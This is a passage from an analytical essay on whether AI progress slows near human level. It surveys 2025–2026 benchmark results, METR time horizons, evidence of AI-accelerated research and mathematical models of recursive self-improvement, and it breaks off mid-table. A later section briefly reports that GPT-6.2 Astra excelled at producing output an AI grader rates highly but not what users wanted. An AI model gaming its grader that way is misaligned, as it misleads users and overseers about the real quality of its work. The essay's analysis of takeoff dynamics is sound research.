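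Training can also change how closely a model follows the rule. The researchers trained some of the models on solutions in which the reasoning for a pair of questions was about as long as the combined reasoning for the two questions answered separately. For the smallest model, the error fell from about 2.4 to 0.7 times the predicted value. The experiments support the claim that more steps lower accuracy, but not the exponential formula. They also provide little evidence about interactions, since most of the difficulty comes from repeating an operation.

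*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) also found a gradual decline when it tested five models on questions about chains of personal relationships. Average accuracy fell from 93.0 percent at level 3 of the study's complexity scale to 88.2 at level 4, 86.0 at level 5 and 82.4 at level 6. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 92.8 percent, while Llama 3.3's fell from 88.4 to 68.8.

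### The 2025 argument about collapse

Much of this work follows a dispute that began in 2025. ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, had shown that models become less accurate as the puzzles grow. In these puzzles, the solver combines clues about, say, who owns which pet and who lives in which house until only one arrangement fits. Apple researchers then argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models built to reason at length fail abruptly once a puzzle passes a certain size, even when they have room to write more.

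Critics replied that some of the answers were too long for the models' output limits and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Both are serious problems. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so listing them at ten tokens per move would take more than 300,000 tokens. River Crossing asks the solver to ferry pairs of people across a river without leaving anyone in unsafe company, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

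These replies don't explain every failure. Checker Jumping always has a solution, and with ten counters on each side it takes only 120 moves, which fit easily within a model's output limit. In the 2026 tests of nine puzzles, several models collapsed at level 2 of Checker Jumping, and almost all did by level 5 or 6. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest. The models therefore had trouble keeping track of the board, which a short program could have done for them.

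### Raising the interaction order

Most of these puzzles get longer as they get harder. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* comes closer to isolating the interactions by raising the number of things a solver must consider together. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2.

In a biology task, the models had to use genetic sequences and a family tree to find organisms that had evolved the same pattern separately. On average, they answered correctly 35 percent of the time when four organisms shared the pattern and 1 percent of the time when 25 did. The number of organisms predicted success much better than prompt length or sequence length. The researchers see this as a limit on how many items a model can relate at once.

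The scoring may be a simpler explanation for the decline. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right organisms, so one mistake made the whole answer wrong. If a model had a 77 percent chance of judging each organism correctly, independently of the others, it would get all four right 35 percent of the time and all 25 right about 0.1 percent of the time, which is less than the actual 1 percent. So the decline doesn't show that individual organisms became harder to judge as the group grew.

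One of the number puzzles comes closer to the search problems that Newman's conjecture suggests. The last number in each row of a grid comes from adding some columns and subtracting others. A 9×9 grid has 256 possible rules, because each of the first eight columns can be added or subtracted, and a 30×30 grid has about 537 million. On the 9×9 grids, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer from eight options 21 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The other two models did no better than guessing, and all three failed on larger grids.

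But a solver doesn't have to try all these rules. Each complete row is an equation, and there are normally enough rows to work out which columns are negative. A computer can solve the equations almost instantly, as it can for sparse parity when the labels contain no errors.

The chemistry tasks give some evidence that connections between facts matter more than the number of facts. In one task, the models checked whether all the molecules in a set had the same formula, which keeps the interaction order at two as molecules are added. Average accuracy rose from 56 percent with five molecules to 71 percent with 50. Accuracy was lower on tasks that required more complicated comparisons, but some of those tasks also required more chemical skill.

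Raising the limit on answer length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens improved accuracy by only two to three percentage points on two of the number puzzles, and hardly at all in chemistry. Even the higher limit may have been too low for some problems.

The researchers also gave the models a chemistry software toolkit for the hardest chemistry task, finding the molecules missing from a family with the same formula. With the toolkit, the models found only 9.4 percent of the missing molecules, compared with 26.0 percent in the main test. The toolkit reads and analyses chemical notation, but the models still had to do the hard part of the task, working out which molecules could exist.

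### Facts scattered through long documents

Long documents create a similar problem when the answer depends on facts spread throughout the text. *Oolong* (2025) tests this. In one type of task, the model has to sort every entry in a long list into categories and then answer a question about the totals. On Oolong's artificial documents, GPT-5 scored 86 out of 100 when the text was 8,000 tokens long and 46 when it was 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91 to 62.

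Length alone doesn't explain the decline. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) notes that leading models can reliably find a single fact in more than a million tokens of text. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 did well at finding one fact as documents grew, but its scores fell when it had to use almost every entry. They began to fall at shorter lengths when it had to use almost every pair of entries, of which a 500-entry document has nearly 125,000.

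On the pairs task with 32,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100. The researchers then stored the document outside the model's input and let GPT-5 write programs to divide it up, pass the pieces to a smaller model and combine the results. The version with the most layers of these calls scored 76.0. GPT-5 scored 43.9 when it could use code to work on the stored document but could not call other models.

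The improvement probably came from dividing the work between the model and a program. The model can label each entry, and the program can then compare all the pairs without missing any and produce the long list of results that the model would otherwise have to write out. On the simpler task of counting labels in a document of 131,000 tokens, the same method raised GPT-5's score only from 44.0 to 58.0. Code helps less there because the model still has to label the entries correctly.

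Scores also depended on the model and how it used code. With the whole document in its input and a more conventional programming setup, GPT-5 scored between 25 and 28 on the pairs task. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, improved only from 0.1 to 17.3 when it could use code on the stored document.

### Has the threshold size moved?

The Oolong scores allow a rough comparison between generations of models. The last column gives the estimated length at which each model's score drops to 50, interpolated between the lengths tested. This length is similar to a threshold size, but it is measured in tokens and based on a score instead of the share of problems solved.

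| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Score drops to 50 at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 87 | 63 | 37 | about 53,000 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 | about 108,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 | about 24,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 | about 40,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 | more than 128,000 |

The threshold roughly doubled from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, and at least tripled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. On short documents, these older and newer models scored almost the same, so a test at 8,000 tokens would have missed nearly all the progress. GPT-5.2 is an exception, since it came out after GPT-5 but scored much lower at every length. The trend in *Oolong* also rests on only a few models.

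The nine-puzzle tests suggest the same trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, typically broke down between levels 1 and 3 on puzzles that had many constraints or required long plans. GPT-5 Pro, released later that year, reached level 5 or 6 on most puzzles. But the levels have no common unit. OpenAI also designed GPT-5 Pro to use more computation on each answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more computation.

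On the pairs task, changing the method made a much larger difference than these changes of generation, and it cost relatively little. GPT-5 alone cost an average of $0.16 per question, while the version that scored 76.0 cost $0.39, about 2.4 times as much. Quadrupling the token limit hardly improved accuracy in the tests of relational complexity. If researchers had tried only longer answers, they might have concluded that the models were close to a ceiling.

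None of these experiments measures how the threshold grows as computation increases tenfold, then a hundredfold, so they don't establish how steeply the computation needed rises with the number of interacting facts. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so their thresholds are not a guide to where the best systems of late 2026 would fail.

There is even less evidence about how these thresholds compare with human performance. In the experiment on personal relationships, people answered only questions at complexity 3, so their results can't show whether they would decline faster or more slowly than the models. Halford's academics reached their limit at about four variables, but on a different task, so it can't be compared directly with a model's threshold.

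## Has AI progress slowed on reaching human level?

If a complexity barrier lies near human level, AI systems should improve until they match skilled people, and then their progress should slow sharply. The best places to look for this slowdown are fields where AI surpassed people long ago and tests that can measure performance above human level.

### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs' Elo ratings rose roughly linearly, and their gains didn't noticeably slow when they passed the best human players. By 2016, Komodo was rated nearly 500 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak.

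Go programs surpassed people even faster. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100 games to none. The earlier version had also trained on human games, so AlphaGo Zero didn't need them to surpass it.

Chess and Go both involve many interacting facts, because the value of a move can depend on pieces all over the board. Superhuman play in these games therefore shows that human level is not a limit on every problem of this kind. But exact rules let a program work out what any sequence of moves leads to, every game ends in a clear result, and a program can play millions of games quickly. A researcher choosing between two drug targets has no such simulator and may wait years for the result, so chess and Go are weak evidence about that sort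 of work. Performance in either game must also plateau at perfect play, because no better moves are left to find.

### Mathematics that people have solved, and mathematics they haven't

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tier 4 contains the hardest of them. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Epoch AI has since reported scores of 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), 31 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

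The corrections probably account for some of that last jump. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems that had affected earlier scores, and an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so errors in the original set may have capped scores below 100 percent. The rise from 5 to 38 percent happened before that update.

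OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems that Epoch AI was scoring. That could have inflated its models' scores, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen (55 percent) than on the other 28 (25 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

FrontierMath also shows a limit that applied to only one generation of models. When GPT-5 was among the leading systems, Epoch AI ran it 32 times, and it solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch AI concluded that less than 70 percent of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Additional runs had nearly stopped yielding newly solved problems, as would happen at a ceiling. Yet ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that none of the others had, and later models solved almost all of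 Tier 4.

A mathematical proof usually combines many facts, though nobody has counted how many each problem requires. The more serious drawback is that somebody already knew the answer to every Tier 4 problem. A perfect score shows that a system can match specialists across many fields, which no single mathematician could do, but the test can't measure ability beyond that.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) went past this limit by using conjectures that were still open in August 2026. It used 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or about two problems.

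The fall from 98 percent to 3 percent at the edge of human knowledge can't show that AI slows down at human level. Adamczewski and Bloom selected problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and favoured difficult ones, so human mathematicians would have scored zero on this set. Later models' scores on the same problems, with the same budget, will be more informative.

Larger claims have followed. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also wrote that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm that the proof establishes the intended statement, it will be strong evidence against a barrier near human level in mathematics.

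### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places an AI system in small turn-based games without instructions. The system must explore to discover the rules and the goal, then plan its moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

GPT-6 Astra's results in September depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models, so the rise during 2026 is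 from less than 1 percent to 62.7 percent. The further 37 points came from changing the harness while using the same model.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one game in which Sol completed all six levels with the changed settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

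With the Standard harness, Astra's gains shrank as it did more reasoning. It scored 38.6 percent at medium effort, 54.8 at high, 59.3 at the next setting and 62.7 at the maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this kind of levelling off as typical. With the other harness, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort setting, far above the ceiling of a little over 63 percent that a researcher might have predicted from the four Standard scores alone.

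Humans can solve all of the games, so a completion score can't measure how far a system has surpassed them. The number of actions is a better guide. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This puts it beyond ordinary people, but the comparison doesn't include expert players.

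The games require a player to combine rules, objects and positions, so they are closer than a quiz to a test of interacting facts. But ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

### The capabilities index

A single test can no longer distinguish new models once they have mastered it. The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of the trend as 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year.

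Neither figure suggests a slowdown. But the index has no point marked "human level", and it doesn't separate tasks with many interacting facts from tasks that are hard for other reasons. It also depends on having tests that the best models haven't yet mastered.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The 80 percent horizon uses an 80 percent success rate instead. METR estimates both from more than a hundred software tasks.

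METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, calculates a doubling time of about three and a half months for the newer models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's task suite then began to run out of difficult tasks, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) warned in March that results were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis. It also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

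On 20 November 2026, METR released measurements from a new suite that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish still doubles every 3.6 months. So the old suite's 16-hour limit came from METR's ability to measure the models rather than from the models' abilities.

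Figures for higher reliability are much lower. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these estimates from the older suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon at 50 percent reliability grew almost two and a half times, while the horizon at 80 percent grew by less than half. This could mean that it is harder to make models reliable than to extend the length of the tasks they can sometimes complete. But the estimates are too uncertain to tell, since the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The 80 percent horizon, which had been near an hour, soon reached four hours with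 Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Longer tasks usually involve more facts, but a long task can also be a series of easy steps. The length of task a model can do without writing any steps down is closer to what Halford measured in people. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, predicted that this time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's result agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's 30-minute estimate, which was based on mathematics alone. Astra reached that level about four years earlier than *Think Fast* predicted. It also scored at least 98 percent on ten of the suite's 37 benchmarks, so this test is also starting to become too easy.

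### How much did the progress cost?

Progress can be steady even when each step takes far more compute than the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold in the year that the capabilities index takes to rise 14 points, so the effective compute needed for each further point rises exponentially.

The same models look different when measured by time horizon. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold a year, in proportion to effective compute. Hardware spending grows only 2.5-fold a year by the same estimates, so developers get more task length per dollar each year. Whether progress is getting more expensive therefore depends on the scale used, and neither scale measures the number of interacting facts. A ceiling would still show on both, and neither has levelled off so far.

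Recent evidence from Anthropic is harder to interpret. METR's staff examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason, and thought help from AI probably explained most of the change. METR also saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast.

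Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. If the economists are right, Anthropic progressed faster by using more resources, as we would expect if gains are getting harder to find. If METR is right, the company's researchers found each gain more easily than before.

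METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered informative, so outsiders can't settle this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. Neither account is consistent with Anthropic having hit a ceiling, at least on tasks with clear answers.

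Matching human performance with a frontier model can be very expensive, even without counting the cost of developing the model. Astra's 99.9 percent score on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, $19,000 would pay for nearly 1,500 attempts, and the test has far fewer games than that.

But the price of a fixed level of performance tends to fall. If algorithms and hardware improve at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, the cost of the same result falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. A $19,000 result would cost about $4,200 after one year and $940 after two. Those rates are for training a model and may not apply exactly to running one.

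Costs also differ widely between companies. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes benchmark graphs from OpenAI in which its November 2026 models often have about the same top scores as Anthropic's but reach any given score far more cheaply. Mowshowitz cautions that companies choose graphs that flatter them. On another index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting and ties with its rivals at the next setting down, so the last small gain in score is expensive.

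A more capable system can also be cheaper to run on the same problem. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent for about $50,000 with reasoning turned off and 62.7 percent for $26,000 at maximum effort. The second run may have cost less because the model thought more at each step and wasted fewer moves.

Total spending is even less useful for detecting rising cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices in October, up 62 percent in a month, but researchers were also giving agents much more to do.

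### What became of Newman's expectations?

In 2023 Newman believed that generative AI was in the fast part of an S-curve. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he expected the curve to flatten "at something well short of superhuman AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He expected rapid progress to resume only after researchers added abilities such as memory and iterative exploration, which he thought might require moving away from large language models.

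None of the measures above had flattened by November 2026. Developers didn't have to replace language models with something else to keep improving them. They trained the models to reason at length, keep notes, use tools and try again after a mistake. Newman had said that roughly these abilities were missing, so he could fairly argue that a new S-curve began before the old one had visibly ended. He seems to have been wrong to expect a pause, but right that something beyond the systems of 2023 was needed. Nobody has yet shown that present systems are superhuman in general, so the curve could still flatten before AI reaches that level.

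Newman also expected human-made data to hold models back, and he thought developers were already beginning to exhaust the best of it. But Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, had told him that models were already producing training data for other models, and Newman thought that using extra computation to improve that data might advance the frontier.

Developers found such a way with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If the model solves a problem in five of 100 attempts, those five become training examples that no person had to write. AlphaGo Zero similarly learned from the results of its games against itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),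 which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics.

So human-made data didn't limit progress in the way Newman expected, but models still depend on it. They start by learning from text that people wrote, and someone has to supply suitable problems and reliable checks. The method also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a problem requires combining ten facts, and knowing only nine of them brings the model no closer to a right answer, as in the sparse parity problem, the model may never succeed and so have nothing to learn from. Problems of that kind could still create the barrier Newman imagined.

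### Tasks without an answer key

Most of this progress has been on tasks whose answers a program can check, and sceptics argue that it is little evidence of progress on other tasks. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

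Naam makes a broader version of this criticism. Using data from inside two AI companies, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that convert capability scores into METR-style horizons give figures 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

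Part of this gap comes from how METR measures time. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant area may need only a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer takes on a METR task. Real assignments can also be vague or impossible. If one in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent reliability overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such assignments and still found a large gap.

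AI agents have kept improving at real work, though. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may not explain all of this improvement, since researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, but it is still hard to reconcile with a plateau.

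Poor feedback can explain AI's weakness in judgment without any complexity barrier, and an imperfect grader can even reward the wrong behavior. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was excellent at extremely hard problems and very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, but bad at working out what its user wanted. Judgment may also be difficult because it combines so many facts at once, but no benchmark in the 2026 record varies the number of facts while keeping everything else the same.

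## Would rising difficulty cap self-improvement or only slow it?

The record so far comes mostly from years when people did most of the work of improving AI. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement will make them better researchers but may also make the next one harder to find. Several writers have built simple mathematical models of these two effects. The models rest on assumed numbers, so they can't predict what will happen, but they show which assumptions lead to a ceiling and which only to slower progress.

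### Gains that shrink every round

Walsh pointed out that an AI system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose it starts with an intelligence of 1 on some agreed scale, and its first improvement adds 1/2. If each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the system reaches 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. Each improvement covers half the remaining distance to 2, so the system never reaches twice its starting intelligence.

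That limit depends on the size of the first gain and on how quickly later gains shrink. When each gain is half the one before, the gains add up to twice the first, so a system that started at 1 and first gained 10 would level off at 21. If its first gain were 1/2 but each later gain were 90 percent of the one before, it would level off at 6.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which passes 2 at the fourth term and eventually passes every number. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms (1/5 to 1/8), the next eight, and each later group twice as long as the one before, so the sum keeps growing by at least 1/2.

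But each group is twice as long as the last. The sum passes 10 only after 12,367 terms and 20 only after about 272 million. A system that made one such improvement a year would keep improving without limit, but its users would barely notice progress after the first few decades.

Whether there is a ceiling therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and neither writer had evidence about that. Yampolskiy added that the gains might not shrink at all, because a better system may make more important discoveries. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" had likewise assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Walsh objected that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability to do it. Yampolskiy considered this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections.

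### Naam's square law

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), Ramez Naam gave a reason why gains might shrink. He started from computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods need work that grows with the square of the problem's size, and supposed that designing minds might be similar. A mind twice as intelligent would then take four times as much work.

In the original version, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent (1/√2) as intelligent as itself. Gwern replied that this makes no sense, because the AI could easily copy itself and get a mind 100 percent as intelligent. The team had also built something better than itself, so a more capable designer should do at least as well.

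Naam first divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied, and he later corrected the figures. In the corrected version, the first AI designs one 40 percent more intelligent than itself, the second designs one 19 percent more intelligent than itself, and no later AI is more than twice as intelligent as the first.

If the team's ability is 1, the AI it built has an ability of 2 and took 2² = 4 units of work. That AI, with twice the team's ability, can do 8 units in the same time, enough to build a mind with an ability of √8, or about 2.83. That mind can do 11.3 units and build one with an ability of 3.36. The next two reach 3.67 and 3.83. The process levels off at 4, because a mind with an ability of 4 can do 16 units of work, exactly enough to build another mind of the same ability.

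This ceiling is real, but it is well above human level: four times the ability of the entire team, which is already much more capable than a skilled individual. Gwern similarly argues that neither I. J. Good nor Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, required intelligence to grow forever. He adds that a process that stops well above human intelligence would still matter enormously.

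The ceiling also depends on every generation having the same time and computing power. Gwern objects that the same law could equally describe how much computation each doubling needs, and that a capable AI might acquire more computing power.

The arithmetic also assumes that every generation starts from scratch. Suppose instead that an AI can build on its predecessor's work, and that it does one unit of work a year for each point of ability. Raising ability from 10 to 11 then takes 121 − 100 = 21 units, or about two years for an AI with an ability of 10. Raising it from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, which is also about two years for an AI with an ability of 100. So under the same square law, ability rises steadily without a ceiling if each generation can keep what the last one achieved. That seems closer to how research works, since even developers who train a new model from the beginning keep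 their code, data and methods.

Naam also pointed to Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores worked on designing better processors. The new processors ran the software used to design the next ones, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. That is still exponential growth, so Intel is evidence against an ever faster takeoff but not evidence for a ceiling. However, the forum essay *Why AI may not foom* notes that the semiconductor industry's research budgets also rose greatly. With a fixed budget, the doublings might well have slowed.

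In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, a friendly rebuttal of Naam, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely. The comparison also fits Naam's model, because a small change to its assumptions removes the ceiling.

### Steady progress instead of an explosion

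In an early 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten noted that chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. He suggested that designing machines might be similar, with exponential increases in a machine's intelligence bringing only linear increases in its design skill.

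In that case intelligence would grow at a speed proportional to its own logarithm. A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100. After a long time *T*, intelligence would be roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. Felten found this kind of diminishing return very plausible but didn't claim to know that it applied.

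Felten's result depends on Elo being the right measure of output. If design skill is more like a chess program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, which have risen exponentially, linear growth no longer follows.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, started from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which

speed of improvement = effort put into improvement / difficulty of improvement.

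Bostrom assumed that an AI system supplies part of the effort to improve itself, so the effort rises with its intelligence. If the difficulty of improvement stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall asked what would happen if difficulty also rose with intelligence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's yearly gain in intelligence is effort divided by difficulty, and that effort equals intelligence plus 1. If difficulty is always 10, the system gains 1.1 units a year at an intelligence of 10 and 10.1 at 100. If difficulty instead equals intelligence plus 10, it gains 0.55 units a year at an intelligence of 10, 0.92 at 100 and 0.99 at 1,000. It keeps improving, but always by less than one unit a year. Benthall himself said this was not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

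Benthall had a second argument that does point towards a ceiling. A system that predicts the world from data can improve its calculations, its speed, its starting assumptions or its data. Its calculations can't get better than perfect, its speed depends on its hardware, and it has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without learning something new. Better data has no known limit, but the system has to interact with the world to get it. He concluded that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting itself.

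That seems right for a machine with fixed hardware and no new information. But it doesn't show how far existing systems are from perfect calculation, and almost all AI developers would give a promising system more chips and data. If those get harder to find as the system grows, growth slows, as in Benthall's first model, rather than reaching a fixed limit.

### The growth exponent

Much of the recent literature uses a more general equation,

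d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*.

*A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. Doubling *A* multiplies d*A*/d*t* by 2^*r*, where *r* is the growth exponent.

In the August 2026 paper that he wrote for Forethought, Toby Ord shows how to derive the exponent from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones's central equation is

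d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*),

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.

The symbol *λ* (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

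The symbol *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* were zero, a fixed group of researchers could keep improving technology by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 1, that percentage halves each time technology doubles.

Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people can, and let *A* be the efficiency of its software. On a fixed amount of computing power *C*, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

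d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

So *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Each time efficiency doubles, the extra researchers raise the percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^*λ*, and the shortage of easy ideas lowers it by a factor of 2^*β*. Growth is exponential if *λ* and *β* are equal, faster than exponential if *λ* is larger, and slower if *β* is larger.

Some writers instead use *r* for *λ*/*β*. Both versions equal 1 when *λ* and *β* are equal, so the threshold is the same, but they usually differ elsewhere. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, for example, the growth exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2.

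*Why AI may not foom* expresses the threshold in terms of how much more work each doubling of capability takes than the last. Suppose that doubling an AI system's workforce always doubles the speed of its research. If each doubling of capability takes twice as much work as the last, the doublings come at regular intervals, because the system doing the work is also twice as capable. If each takes more than twice as much, the intervals grow. Naam's square law, under which each doubling takes four times as much work, gives *r* = 0 when every generation can build on the last.

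The table shows how capability would grow in four cases. In each, it starts at 1 and initially rises at 0.1 a year.

| *r* | Example | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years | After 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
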